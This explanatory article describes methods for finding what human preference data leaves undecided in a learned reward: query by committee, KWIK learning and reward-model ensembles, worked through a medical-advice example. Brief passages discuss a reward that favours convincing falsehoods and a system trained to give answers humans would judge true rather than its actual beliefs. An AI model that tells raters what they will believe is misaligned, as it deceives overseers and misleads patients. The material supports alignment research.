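# Detecting Reward Ambiguity Through Disagreement Among Learned Hypotheses

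## Why human judgments leave a learned reward ambiguous

Detecting reward ambiguity through disagreement is a machine learning technique for finding what a set of human judgments leaves undecided. Developers train many AI systems on people's opinions about which of two behaviours is better, and those opinions usually fit more than one account of what the people wanted. The technique is to learn several such accounts at once, look for cases where they conflict, and ask a person to judge those cases.

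A reward function is a rule that gives each outcome or reply a number for how good it is. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward function, but for most of what people want from an AI system, nobody knows how to write the rule down. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. Any formula would have to use the robot's sensor readings, and a robot can score very well on a simple formula without making the eggs people wanted. Christiano and colleagues instead learned the rule from human judgments. A reward model is a neural network trained on such judgments to act as a reward function. The policy is the system that acts, such as the robot or a chatbot, and training changes its behaviour until it scores well on the reward model.

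In their setup, three processes run at the same time. The policy acts in a simulated environment, contractors watch pairs of one- to two-second clips of its behaviour and pick the better clip, and an algorithm refits the reward model to all the choices so far. Each choice, called a preference comparison, took a contractor three to five seconds, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to text, where the reward function takes a prompt x and a reply y and returns a score r(x, y). An earlier version of their system asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but these tended to drift as the policy changed.

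### From choices to scores

A comparison contains no number, so something has to connect "this one is better" to a score. The usual link is the Bradley–Terry model, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as the canonical basis for a reward model. It gives every item a hidden positive strength p, and the chance that a judge picks item i over item j is p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as e^r, where r is the reward, turns this into

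P(y2 preferred to y1) = σ(r(x, y2) − r(x, y1)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose a reward model gives one reply a score of 3 and another a score of 1. The difference is 2, and σ(2) ≈ 0.88, so the model predicts that a person will choose the first reply about 88 times out of 100. If the scores were equal, it would predict 50. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the odds of one beating the other.

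Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Because only the differences matter, adding 10 to the score of every reply changes no prediction, so some differences between reward functions are harmless. Ambiguity becomes a problem when reward functions make the same predictions on the comparisons people have judged but different predictions elsewhere.

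### Four hypotheses that fit the same judgments

Take an assistant that gives medical advice. Its developers have collected ten thousand comparisons, and in every one of them the preferred reply is correct, warm and longer, while the rejected reply is wrong, curt and shorter. Raters recognised the correct reply as correct each time. Here are four reward hypotheses, that is, four candidate reward functions that fit these judgments:

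- A rewards accuracy.
- W rewards warmth.
- L rewards length.
- B rewards whatever the rater would believe to be accurate.

Suppose each hypothesis gives 2 points to a reply that has its property and 0 to a reply that lacks it. In every training comparison, the preferred reply then leads by 2 points under all four hypotheses (A, W, L and B), so each predicts the human choice with probability 0.88. The probability of the whole dataset is 0.88 to the power of 10,000 under each hypothesis, and no comparison favours one over another. Blends of the four fit equally well, so the number of possible hypotheses is unlimited. For example, a reward function that gives half a point for each of the four properties produces the same 2-point lead.

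Suppose a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen. One reply reads, "No. The combination raises the risk of serious bleeding." The other spends three kind paragraphs on how stressful pain can be and assures the patient that the combination is fine. A scores the short reply higher, while W and L score the long one higher. B scores the short reply higher if the rater knows about the bleeding risk, and the long one higher if the kind paragraphs convince the rater.

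| Comparison | A | W | L | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training pair: correct, warm, long against wrong, curt, short | first | first | first | first |
| Correct, curt, short against false, warm, long | first | second | second | first if the rater spots the falsehood, otherwise second |
| Warm, short against curt, long, both correct and believed | tie | first | second | tie |

Real datasets are messier than the example, but these properties do occur together. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, had 1,454 people in the United States each rate one reply, written by either a physician or ChatGPT, to a real patient's question from an online forum. Among participants who believed a physician was the author, the chatbot's replies averaged 3.65 out of 5 for empathy, compared with 2.58 for the physicians' replies, and 4.19 for quality of information,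 compared with 3.22. Trust ratings followed the same pattern. *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots* found that chatbots also gave longer and more detailed answers than physicians, but did not check whether the extra detail was correct. A lay rating of "quality" measures how good the information seemed, which puts it closer to B than to A.

Training can also change these properties in different directions. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) fine-tuned five language models, including GPT-4o, on replies rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. The warm versions gave wrong answers 7.43 percentage points more often on average, and 8.6 points more often on medical questions. Two of the models were also fine-tuned on replies in a cold style, and these versions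 did about as well as the originals or better. The warm replies were also shorter than the originals, at 734 characters against 877. Policies trained on W, A and L could therefore behave quite differently from one another.

Ziegler and colleagues encountered this ambiguity in their experiment. They told labelers to penalise inaccurate summaries but gave no instruction about copying. The resulting policy copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. By the researchers' own check, 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries were accurate, and labelers preferred the policy's summaries to ones written by humans. The researchers suggested that copying may be the easiest way to be accurate, or that hurried labelers may have checked for copying because it is quick to check, in which case the reward model had learned the labelers'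 shortcut. They could not tell from the comparisons they had collected which explanation was right.

Large public datasets contain milder versions of the same problem. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined a sample of 2,500 comparisons from one widely used dataset. When only one of the two replies had list formatting, annotators had picked that reply 65.5% of the time, so a reward model can lower its training error by detecting bullet points. The researchers also tested what preference models had learned by building pairs of replies that differed mainly in one property, such as padding or vagueness. The models' choices conflicted with the human majority on 39.4% of these pairs.

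Hypothesis B is worth taking seriously even though nobody sets out to reward convincing falsehoods. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI system that developers train to answer questions, including questions about things the developers cannot observe. Rewarding correct answers may produce a system that reports what it believes, or one that gives the answers humans would evaluate as true. The paper proves that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can rule out the second outcome with certainty, even when all the feedback during training is correct. The theorem concerns the trained system, but the same difficulty arises one step earlier, in the reward, because A and B agree on every training pair if raters are right about all of them.

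### What more data can and cannot fix

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many different predictors that do about equally well on held-out data, meaning examples from the same source that the developers kept back for testing. They trained models for medical imaging, language processing and several other uses, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. Models with the same held-out performance behaved differently under tests that resembled real use. Reward ambiguity is underspecification in a reward function. Holding back a thousand of the medical comparisons would not expose it, because all four hypotheses would get every one right.

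Ambiguity resembles a more familiar fault, in which a wrong rule fits the data better than the right one. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Ink predicted the diagnosis so well that ignoring it would have made the classifier less accurate. In the medical-advice example, by contrast, A fits exactly as well as L. But if raters had sometimes chosen a warm falsehood over a curt truth, W would fit better than A, and the developers would have a harder problem than ambiguity.

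Whether more labels help depends on the kind of uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, explain the distinction by comparing a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person might put 50% on each answer in both cases. The uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric because no further information about it will help, whereas the uncertainty about the word is epistemic because a dictionary would resolve it.

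Human labels contain plenty of the first kind. When two researchers on Ziegler and colleagues' team each picked the best of four summaries, they agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random picks, even though both were trying to do it properly. Collecting more answers to such a question only measures the split more exactly. Christiano and colleagues allowed for some of this by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which changes the 0.88 in the earlier calculation to 0.84. Whether the developers of the medical assistant want accuracy or length is a "kichwa" question, with an answer that the developers know.

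Yet ten thousand more comparisons of the same sort would not reveal that answer. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, shows why with a simple construction. Every training example sits at point 0, where the labels are fair coin flips, while the label at point 1 equals a hidden bit. A single example from point 1 reveals the bit, but even a million from point 0 give no information about it. The textbook description of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data removes should therefore specify where the data come from. Young also shows that if a small fraction η of ordinary data falls at point 1, n labels achieve almost nothing until n reaches roughly 1/η. If one medical comparison in fifty thousand set a curt truth against a warm falsehood, random labelling would need roughly fifty thousand labels to find one, though someone who knew what to look for could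 write one in a minute.

### The steps of the method

Disagreement among hypotheses is a way of knowing what to look for. The procedure runs as follows.

1. Produce hypotheses: learn several reward functions that all fit the judgments collected so far.
2. Score disagreement: define a number, the acquisition score, that measures how far the hypotheses conflict on a candidate question. An ordinary training pair would score zero for A, W, L and B, and the ibuprofen pair would score high.
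3. Search for inputs: go through a pool of candidate questions, or generate new ones, and keep those with the highest scores.
4. Ask a person to judge them.
5. Update: refit the hypotheses, or shift weight toward those that predicted the answer, and go back to scoring.

In the running example, each hypothesis starts with a weight of 25%. The rater, who knows about the bleeding risk, is asked about ibuprofen and picks the short reply. That choice had a probability of 0.88 under A and B and 0.12 under W and L. Multiplying the weights by these probabilities and rescaling them to sum to one leaves A and B with 44% each and W and L with 6% each. This one answer separates A and B from W and L, which ten thousand others could not do, but A and B remain equally likely.

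Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, built a recent version for robots. A person demonstrates how to carry a mug of coffee, keeping it well away from a laptop but paying little attention to how near it passes to a bystander. The robot's software detects from the demonstrations which properties the person handled consistently. It then sets up a probability distribution over reward functions that is narrow for the laptop's importance, flat for the bystander's, and concentrated near zero for that of an irrelevant apple on the table. Next, it selects pairs of movements whose comparison should be most informative about the reward, in practice pairs that differ in distance to the bystander. The person picks one movement from each pair, and the distribution narrows.

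The usefulness of this procedure depends partly on whether the models disagree about things people value. Two reward models can disagree about a pair of replies because one scores bullet points oddly, and a person then spends time on something unimportant. Models can also agree when they should not. If the developers had learned only W and L, both would score the false ibuprofen reply higher, and the procedure would never flag the case.

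The other is whether people can answer what the procedure asks. Merker and colleagues had their robot tell the person which property to focus on, and in their user study these explanations improved the learned reward. Missing knowledge is a worse problem than inattention, which can be fixed. Suppose the kind paragraphs about ibuprofen convince the rater, who picks the long reply. W, L and B all predicted that choice, and the same arithmetic as before cuts the weight on A from 25% to about 4%. A and B differ only on replies the rater is mistaken about, so an unaided rater will answer any question that could separate them in favour of B.

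## Query by committee: asking where consistent hypotheses disagree

The idea of asking about cases where hypotheses disagree is older than reward models. *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) proposed it for learning rules with two possible answers, such as whether a number is above or below a threshold. The problems in the paper were simple enough to calculate how fast the method learns, but the calculation rests on several assumptions, none of which fits human judgments about rewards well.

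The method works on the version space, which is the set of all hypotheses that agree with every answer so far. For the medical assistant, the ten thousand comparisons left A, W, L, B and their blends in the version space. The best question divides this set into two equal halves, because either answer then rules out half of it. For most models, though, nobody can measure the version space well enough to find such a question, and ordinary training returns only a single hypothesis from somewhere inside it. Seung and colleagues therefore took a sample:

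1. Draw an even number of hypotheses at random from the version space. This sample is the committee.
2. Find an input to which half the members give one answer and half give the other.
3. Ask a person for the correct answer.
4. Discard every hypothesis that gave the wrong answer, draw a new committee from the rest, and repeat.

As the committee grows, an input that splits its members evenly comes closer to halving the version space. The smallest committee has two members, and any input on which they disagree can serve as the query.

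Suppose the only hypotheses are A, W, L and B, the committee is two independent draws from them, and the rater knows about the bleeding risk. The ibuprofen question splits the four hypotheses evenly, so the two committee members disagree half the time. The rater's choice of the short reply permanently eliminates W and L. In the earlier calculation, which allowed for noisy choices, they each kept 6% of the weight.

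### The high-low game

In a guessing game, an unknown threshold lies between 0 and 1, and the task is to predict whether any given number is above or below it. The threshold could be the length at which a rater starts to find medical answers too long, where 0 is an empty reply and 1 is a full page.

Suppose the threshold is 0.62. Before any questions, the version space is the whole interval from 0 to 1. Two random draws from it give 0.31 and 0.84. These two hypotheses disagree about every number between them, so 0.50 is a suitable number to ask about. It lies below the threshold, which leaves the interval from 0.50 to 1. The next draws are 0.58 and 0.91, the question is about 0.70, and the answer "above" leaves 0.50 to 0.70. Draws of 0.53 and 0.66 then lead to a question about 0.60, and the answer "below" leaves 0.60 to 0.70. After three questions, a tenth of the original interval remains.

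The error shrinks in proportion to the interval. A threshold guessed at random from the interval gives a wrong answer when the input falls between the guess and the true threshold. Two random points in an interval are on average a third of its length apart, so with inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1, the chance of a mistake is a third of the interval's length. Here it has fallen from 33% to 3.3%.

Random questions are much less efficient. When the interval is 0.60 to 0.70, nine out of ten random numbers fall outside it, where earlier answers already determine the label. As the interval narrows, more labels are wasted, and the error after m labels falls only in proportion to 1/m.

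Freund, Seung and colleagues calculated the information gain for a committee of two in *Information, prediction, and query by committee*. Their version takes random inputs one at a time, draws a fresh pair of hypotheses for each, and sends the input to a person only if the pair disagree. Each answer yields about 0.84 bits of information on average, compared with 1 bit for an exact halving. An answer leaves 60% of the interval's length on average, however narrow the interval has become, so the error falls exponentially with the number of answers. The table gives the average chance of a mistake under these rules.

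| Answers so far | Random inputs | Committee of two | Exact halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 5 | 9.5% | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 5.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 20 | 3.0% | 0.001% | 0.00003% |

Random labelling would need about 55,000 answers to match the committee's twenty.

Seung and colleagues found the same contrast for the perceptron, a rule that multiplies each property of an input by a weight, adds up the results and answers according to whether the sum is positive. The simplest reward functions work this way, giving fixed weights to properties such as accuracy, warmth and length and predicting a noiseless comparison by adding up the weighted differences between the two replies. However, a committee of two did hardly better than random inputs while labels were few relative to the number of weights, and gained its advantage only later.

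### The condition for exponential learning

Informative questions do not always reduce the error. Suppose the rater has two unknown cut-offs for length, one for medical answers and one for legal answers, and users ask for both equally often. A learner could halve the medical interval with every question, gaining a full bit each time, yet never improve on legal answers. *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1997) uses a similar two-threshold problem to argue against constructing questions purely for their information. A committee that filters real inputs also learns about legal answers, because they keep turning up and the members keep disagreeing about them. Constructed inputs can also be impossible to label. The paper describes an earlier attempt to teach a network handwriting with constructed images, many of which contained no recognisable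 character.

The 1997 paper then proves a general theorem with two conditions. One is that the class of hypotheses has a finite VC dimension d, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible combination. The other is a positive lower bound on information gain: the expected gain from the next question must stay above some fixed g > 0, whatever questions came before. If both hold, then with probability at least 1 − δ the procedure reaches an error below ε using fewer than

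n = (10(d + 1) / g) × ln(4m / δ)

labels, where m is a bound on the number of unlabelled inputs it looks through. Since m grows roughly as 1/ε, the number of labels grows only as log(1/ε).

The labels of m random inputs carry total information that grows only with log m, because a learnable rule soon makes most labels predictable. The answers to the committee's questions carry at least g bits each on average, so their total grows linearly with the number of questions. The questions are a subset of the inputs, so their answers cannot carry more information than all the labels together. The gaps between questions must therefore grow exponentially, and a long gap means that two random members of the version space rarely disagree. Given the evidence so far, the true rule is itself like a random draw from the version space, so a random hypothesis rarely disagrees with the truth either, and disagreement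 can be used to estimate error.

It also includes a rule for stopping after a long enough run of inputs without disagreement. For an error of 1% with a 5% chance of failure, the procedure can stop after 20 queries once about 1,030 consecutive inputs produce no disagreement.

The method reduces the number of labels needed, but not the amount of searching. Seung and colleagues noted that the time to find a question the committee disagrees on grows as the inverse of the error. If A and W disagree on only one medical comparison in fifty thousand, a committee of the two still has to go through about fifty thousand comparisons to find it. A computer does this search, however, so the rater has to answer only one question.

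Freund and colleagues showed that the condition on information gain holds for a family of problems in which each answer cuts a convex version space with a plane. They proved a lower bound of 0.67 bits per question in any number of dimensions and extended the analysis to perceptrons. Their earlier paper argued that the same bound covers layered neural networks with smooth units once the version space has become small, though the argument still requires exact random draws from the version space. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) reports, however, that exponential gains typically appear only for relatively simple classes, such as linear classifiers, and under favourable noise.

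### What the assumptions mean for rewards

The theorem assumes that the true rule is in the starting set. For rewards, this means that one of the candidates must already be what people want. If the set held only W and L, the first question to separate them would eliminate one. With no disagreement left, the stopping rule would end the procedure, leaving a reward function that ignores accuracy. Bayesian methods, which weight hypotheses instead of discarding them, also need the truth in their starting set.

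Answers also have to be noiseless, because one wrong answer removes the true rule permanently. Christiano and colleagues allowed for 10% of answers being random, which makes 5% of answers wrong. At that rate, the chance of at least one wrong answer in 20 questions is 64%. A rater who is mistaken about ibuprofen also eliminates A with a single choice. Contradictory answers can leave the version space empty, which *An Active Learning Framework for Constructing High-fidelity Mobility Maps* (2020) gives as one reason query by committee has few practical applications.

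Finally, the members must be random draws from the version space. *Large deviations for the perceptron model and consequences for active learning* (2019) notes that exact halving needs an infinite committee, uniform sampling and an unlimited supply of inputs. In place of uniform sampling, its experiments trained several perceptrons from random starting points and checked that they were reasonably spread out. Committees of neural reward models are built the same way, but with far less assurance that their members are spread out. If training nearly always finds L before A, all ten members of a committee may be versions of L.

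### Knows-what-it-knows learning

Query by committee also assumes that inputs keep coming from the same distribution. A policy in training breaks this assumption, because its replies change as it learns to score well. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) drops the assumption. In its framework, KWIK, inputs can arrive in any order, including an adversarial one. For each input, the learner must either give an answer accurate to within ε or output "I don't know", after which it sees the correct answer. A single inaccurate answer counts as failure, and the learner can output "I don't know" only a limited number of times.

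Their opening example illustrates reward ambiguity using costs instead of rewards. An agent moves along routes whose steps each have three known properties, and the cost of a step is a weighted sum of these with unknown weights. The agent has seen a step with properties [1, 1, 1] cost 3 and a step with [1, 0, 0] cost 1. Weights of [1, 1, 1] fit these observations, and so do the true weights, [1, 2, 0]. Every set of weights that fits gives a cost of 2 for a step with [0, 1, 1], so the agent can be sure of that cost without knowing the weights. For a step with [0, 0, 1], however, the first set gives a cost of 1 and the true weights give 0. An agent that assumes the weights are [1, 1, 1] expects the top route to cost 14, keeps to the middle route at 13, and never discovers that the top one costs 12. A KWIK learner outputs "I don't know" for [0, 0, 1], which gives the agent a reason to try the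 top route.

With a finite list of hypotheses and noiseless answers, the algorithm answers when all surviving hypotheses agree. Otherwise it asks, then discards the hypotheses that were wrong. Each question removes at least one hypothesis, so a list of N hypotheses needs at most N − 1 questions. The paper's example is a bar where one regular starts fights and another prevents them. With ten regulars there are 90 possible pairs of culprit and peacemaker, so 89 questions are enough to predict fights for all 1,024 possible groups. About seven would be enough if every question could halve the list, but the algorithm may need more because it must never guess and somebody else controls the order of the inputs. For a rule with d weights, noise raises the limit from d questions to roughly d³/ε⁴.

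### Inductive ambiguity identification

The idea entered AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, partly through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) listed "inductive ambiguity identification" first among eight research problems. The goal is a system that notices when its training data leave the right classification of a new case badly underdetermined, and asks a person only then. They illustrate the problem with an old parable about an army network that learned to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The Soviet tanks had all been photographed on sunny days and the American tanks on cloudy days, and the network had learned to detect brightness. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich told them a similar story about a classifier in his laboratory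 that identified insects by the size of the bubbles in the microscope slides.

A KWIK learner with one hypothesis for tank type and another for brightness would output "I don't know" on a sunny picture of an American tank. Taylor and colleagues saw this as promising but far from sufficient, because efficient KWIK algorithms existed only for simple classes and the guarantees required one of the learner's hypotheses to be correct. A variant that relaxes this requirement can need a number of labels exponential in the number of weights, even for linear rules. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017) describes a weaker requirement called a "grain of truth", under which the system's starting beliefs must give every possible rule at least 1/k of its true probability, for some fixed k.

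Noticing an ambiguity is also different from locating a boundary precisely. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, asks whether a red strawberry, a red apple and a red cherry, contrasted with a yellow carrot, are examples of red fruits or red objects. A learner could ask a hundred questions about how red an object must be without ever asking about a red car, which would distinguish the two hypotheses. Random committees are prone to this. If 90% of the version space consists of brightness rules with slightly different cut-offs and 10% consists of rules about tanks, a committee of two contains one of each kind only 18% of the time. Most of the others contain two brightness rules, which can disagree only about the cut-off.

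In later work on asking for help, greater disagreement makes the system more likely to ask. The imitation system in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) keeps the most probable models of a human demonstrator and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. It asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. If one model gives two actions probabilities of 70% and 30% and another gives them 20% and 80%, the system takes the first action 20% of the time and the second 30%, and asks the remaining 50%.

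Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, showed how much such guarantees depend on the problem's structure. In general, a learner that can make irreparable mistakes must either keep asking its mentor at a constant rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. They avoid this result by assuming that the mentor's behaviour belongs to a learnable class and that what is safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones. Under these assumptions, the learner comes to ask only rarely and does almost as well as the mentor. Because the guarantee only compares the learner with the mentor, it holds even if the mentor is wrong about ibuprofen.

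## Ensembles of reward models

Query by committee needs random draws from the version space, and nobody knows how to make them for a neural network with billions of weights. Researchers instead train several reward models, called an ensemble, on the same comparisons and treat the spread of their scores as a measure of uncertainty.

Each member starts from a base model, a language model already trained to predict text. The base model's last layer gives a probability for every possible next word. Developers replace it with a small layer that turns the network's internal summary of a prompt and reply into a single score. The new layer's weights start random, and training on the comparisons adjusts them, often along with the rest of the network. To get another member, developers change something in this process and repeat it.

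### Where the differences come from

| What changes | What can differ between members | Cost of another member |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights of the final layer | Only that layer, if the rest stays fixed | Very low |
| Sample of comparisons | Whatever training adjusts | One more training run |
| Fine-tuning seed | Every layer, but from a shared starting point | One more fine-tuning run |
| Pretraining seed | Every layer from the beginning | One more pretraining run |
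| Base model | Every layer, the architecture and the training text | Low if a suitable model is public, otherwise very high |

Resampling means drawing as many comparisons as the dataset contains, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and each member misses about 37% of them. This helps when a few comparisons carry a lot of information. If the medical dataset contained a single comparison of a curt, true reply with a warm, false one, about 37% of the members would never see it, and they might score such replies differently from the rest. If the dataset contained no such comparison, the samples would all be similar, and accuracy, warmth and length would still fit each of them equally well.

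The fine-tuning seed sets the random initial weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples, but its effect can be larger than this suggests. D'Amour and colleagues took five copies of BERT, a language model with 340 million weights, that differed only in their pretraining seed, and fine-tuned each copy 20 times. Changing either seed substantially changed how much the resulting models relied on stereotypes as a shortcut.

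Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion weights, and fine-tuned each one into a reward model five times per task. On summaries of Reddit posts, the 25 largest reward models averaged 71.4% accuracy on held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Accuracy gave little reason to prefer one over another, but they disagreed on less familiar replies, especially when they came from different pretraining runs.

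### From full copies to small heads

Fully fine-tuning each copy gives training the most freedom, since every weight can change. It is also the most expensive option. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) looks at cheaper designs because training separate models is expensive. Memory is another obstacle. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes, and five copies take up 700.

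Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps one fixed copy of the language model and learns a small correction to its weight matrices for each ensemble member. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the correction can be the product of a 4,096 × 16 matrix and a 16 × 4,096 matrix, so training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning* (Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph, 2023) points out that a large ensemble of these adapters needs little more computation than the original model.

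Building an ensemble from LoRA adapters can reduce its diversity. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that adapters with different random initializations gave unsatisfactory uncertainty estimates, probably because the members were too alike. Zhai and colleagues added a training term that pushes the adapters' weight corrections apart. Different corrections can still produce the same scores, so the term encourages disagreement only indirectly.

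The true ensemble that needs the least compute puts many small networks, called heads, on top of one frozen language model, whose weights never change. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) used this design to choose which replies a judge should compare, with another language model as the judge in place of people. For each prompt and reply, the frozen model produces an embedding, a list of numbers taken from its last layer. Each of 20 heads, with two layers of 128 units, turns the embedding into a score. If the embedding has 2,560 numbers, a head has about 344,000 weights, so all 20 together have fewer than 7 million, compared with 4 billion in the frozen model. Generating the candidate replies took an estimated 600 GPU-hours, while repeatedly selecting pairs and retraining the heads took 32 in total.

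The ensemble's reward for a reply is the mean of its K heads' scores, and its uncertainty is their standard deviation:

r(x, y) = (1/K) Σ r_k(x, y)

u(x, y) = √[ Σ (r_k(x, y) − r(x, y))² / (K − 1) ]

The upper bound on the reward is r + βu and the lower bound is r − βu, where β is a multiplier that Melikidze and colleagues set to 1 or 2. The reward bounds for two replies also bound the probability that a person prefers the first. The highest plausible probability is σ(upper bound of the first − lower bound of the second), and the lowest is σ(lower bound of the first − upper bound of the second).

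Suppose the heads give the short ibuprofen reply a mean reward of 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the long one a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 1. With β = 1, the short reply's reward lies between 1 and 2, and the long one's between 0 and 2. The means alone give a 62% probability that a person will choose the short reply, but the bounds give a range from σ(−1) = 27% to σ(2) = 88%.

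These formulas require two corrections to the training. One head might score a pair of replies at 12 and 10, and another at 2 and 0. Both predict the same choice, yet the standard deviation for each reply is about 7. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the choices a single reward model predicts, but it can distort the spread across an ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty on the square of the two scores' sum, which in this example pulls both heads toward 1 and −1. Melikidze and colleagues use the same penalty and add a second, called an anchor, that keeps each head near its own random starting weights so that the heads do not all converge on one solution.

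Dropout is a substitute for an ensemble that needs only one trained model. It sets a random selection of the network's activations to zero at each training step. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this after training, so scoring the same reply 20 times gives 20 slightly different scores, and their spread serves as the uncertainty estimate. However, these 20 versions share all their weights. If the model detects length through hundreds of activations, removing a tenth of them will rarely produce a version that ignores length.

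### What a frozen model rules out

Heads on a frozen model can disagree only about properties that the model's embeddings represent. If two replies have the same embedding, each head gives both the same score, whatever its weights.

Suppose the embedding represents only warmth and length, and a head scores a reply by adding the two with weights w and l. Any head with w + l = 2 gives the preferred reply its 2-point lead in every medical training pair. It also scores the false ibuprofen reply, which is warm and long, 2 points above the true one, so even a thousand such heads would agree on the wrong reply.

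Now suppose the embedding also represents accuracy, with weight a. The training pairs require a + w + l = 2, so the falsehood's lead, w + l − a, equals 2 − 2a. A head with a = 0 puts the falsehood 2 points ahead, while one with a = 2 puts it 2 points behind. Heads can now disagree while fitting the same labels, so the ensemble might flag the question.

Separating A from B requires more of the embedding, which would have to represent both whether a claim is true and whether the rater would believe it. Even if it represents both, a small head may be unable to extract them. Adapters and full fine-tuning can change the embedding, but they still start from what the base model learned.

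### RewardUQ

Most researchers who used these designs picked one without comparing it with the others. *RewardUQ* (Yang, Stante and colleagues, 2026) compares four methods on the same data.

| Method | Source of the spread | What training adjusts | Base model sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small heads | 20 heads | The heads | 0.6 to 32 billion weights |
| LoRA | 8 adapters, each with its own final layer | Adapters throughout the network | 0.6 to 4 billion |
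| Dropout | 20 random masks before the final layer | One whole model | 0.6 to 4 billion |
| Bayesian linear head | A probability distribution over one layer's weights | That layer | 0.6 to 32 billion |

The dropout method fine-tunes a policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It computes a reply's reward from how much fine-tuning raised the reply's log probability.

The base models came from two families, the general-purpose Qwen 3 series and the Qwen 3 branch of Skywork-Reward-V2, a series of ready-made reward models. The developers of Skywork-Reward-V2 had already fine-tuned the models in that branch, which have up to 8 billion weights, on about 26 million preference pairs. Yang and colleagues tuned each method on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 62,000 training comparisons, and repeated the training on two other datasets of about 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons.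 They tested the trained models on RewardBench, a benchmark of comparisons covering chat, safety and reasoning.

Accuracy had two parts. The win rate is the share of pairs in which the model scores the preferred reply higher. A prediction also counts as confident if the two replies' reward intervals do not overlap. A good method makes many confident correct predictions and few confident wrong ones, and a ranking score combines the two:

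score = CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T)

Here T and F are the numbers of correct and wrong predictions, and CT and CF are the numbers of each that are confident. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 pairs right, and is confident in 480 of its correct predictions and 40 of its 200 wrong ones. Its score is 480/840 − 40/360 = 0.46.

Calibration measures whether predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Among pairs where the model gives one reply an 80% chance, people should have preferred that reply about 80% of the time. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probability and the true frequency. A second measure averages how far the true frequency falls outside the bounds. In tuning, Yang and colleagues discarded settings that exceeded 0.05 on the calibration error or 0.01 on the bound error, then picked the remaining settings with the highest ranking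 score.

The choice and size of the base model mattered most. Ensembles built on Skywork models consistently had higher win rates and more confident correct predictions than those built on generic Qwen 3 models. Small heads and the Bayesian head gained the most from Skywork models because they can't change the embeddings they receive. On generic Qwen 3 models, both did worse than adapters and dropout. The Bayesian head came first in most settings, but small heads beat it on UltraFeedback, so Yang and colleagues do not recommend one method over the rest. They attribute the diminishing returns from larger models to overconfidence.

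Calibration differed less, with calibration error typically below 0.10 and bound error below 0.04. One exception was the small-head ensemble on the 32-billion-weight Qwen 3 model, whose bound error rose sharply, perhaps from overfitting. Smaller models gave more predictions close to 50%, and their other predictions were slightly overconfident.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) reports similarly mixed results. Keeping only the replies with the lowest uncertainty, as estimated by dropout or a deep ensemble, generally gave more reliable rewards than keeping random replies, but the benefit varied between datasets and measures.

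These results are better evidence of how well the methods predict than of how well they find ambiguity. An ensemble of identical copies never disagrees, so it counts as confident about everything. If it gets 900 of 1,000 pairs right, its ranking score is 900/920 − 100/280 = 0.62, well above the 0.46 of the less accurate ensemble whose uncertainty was informative. The calibration measures are averages, so one ambiguous pair in fifty thousand would hardly affect them. The multiplier β, which partly determines how many predictions count as confident, was 2 for small heads and dropout but 0.5 for the Bayesian head. Yang and colleagues deliberately left out the effect on later policy training.

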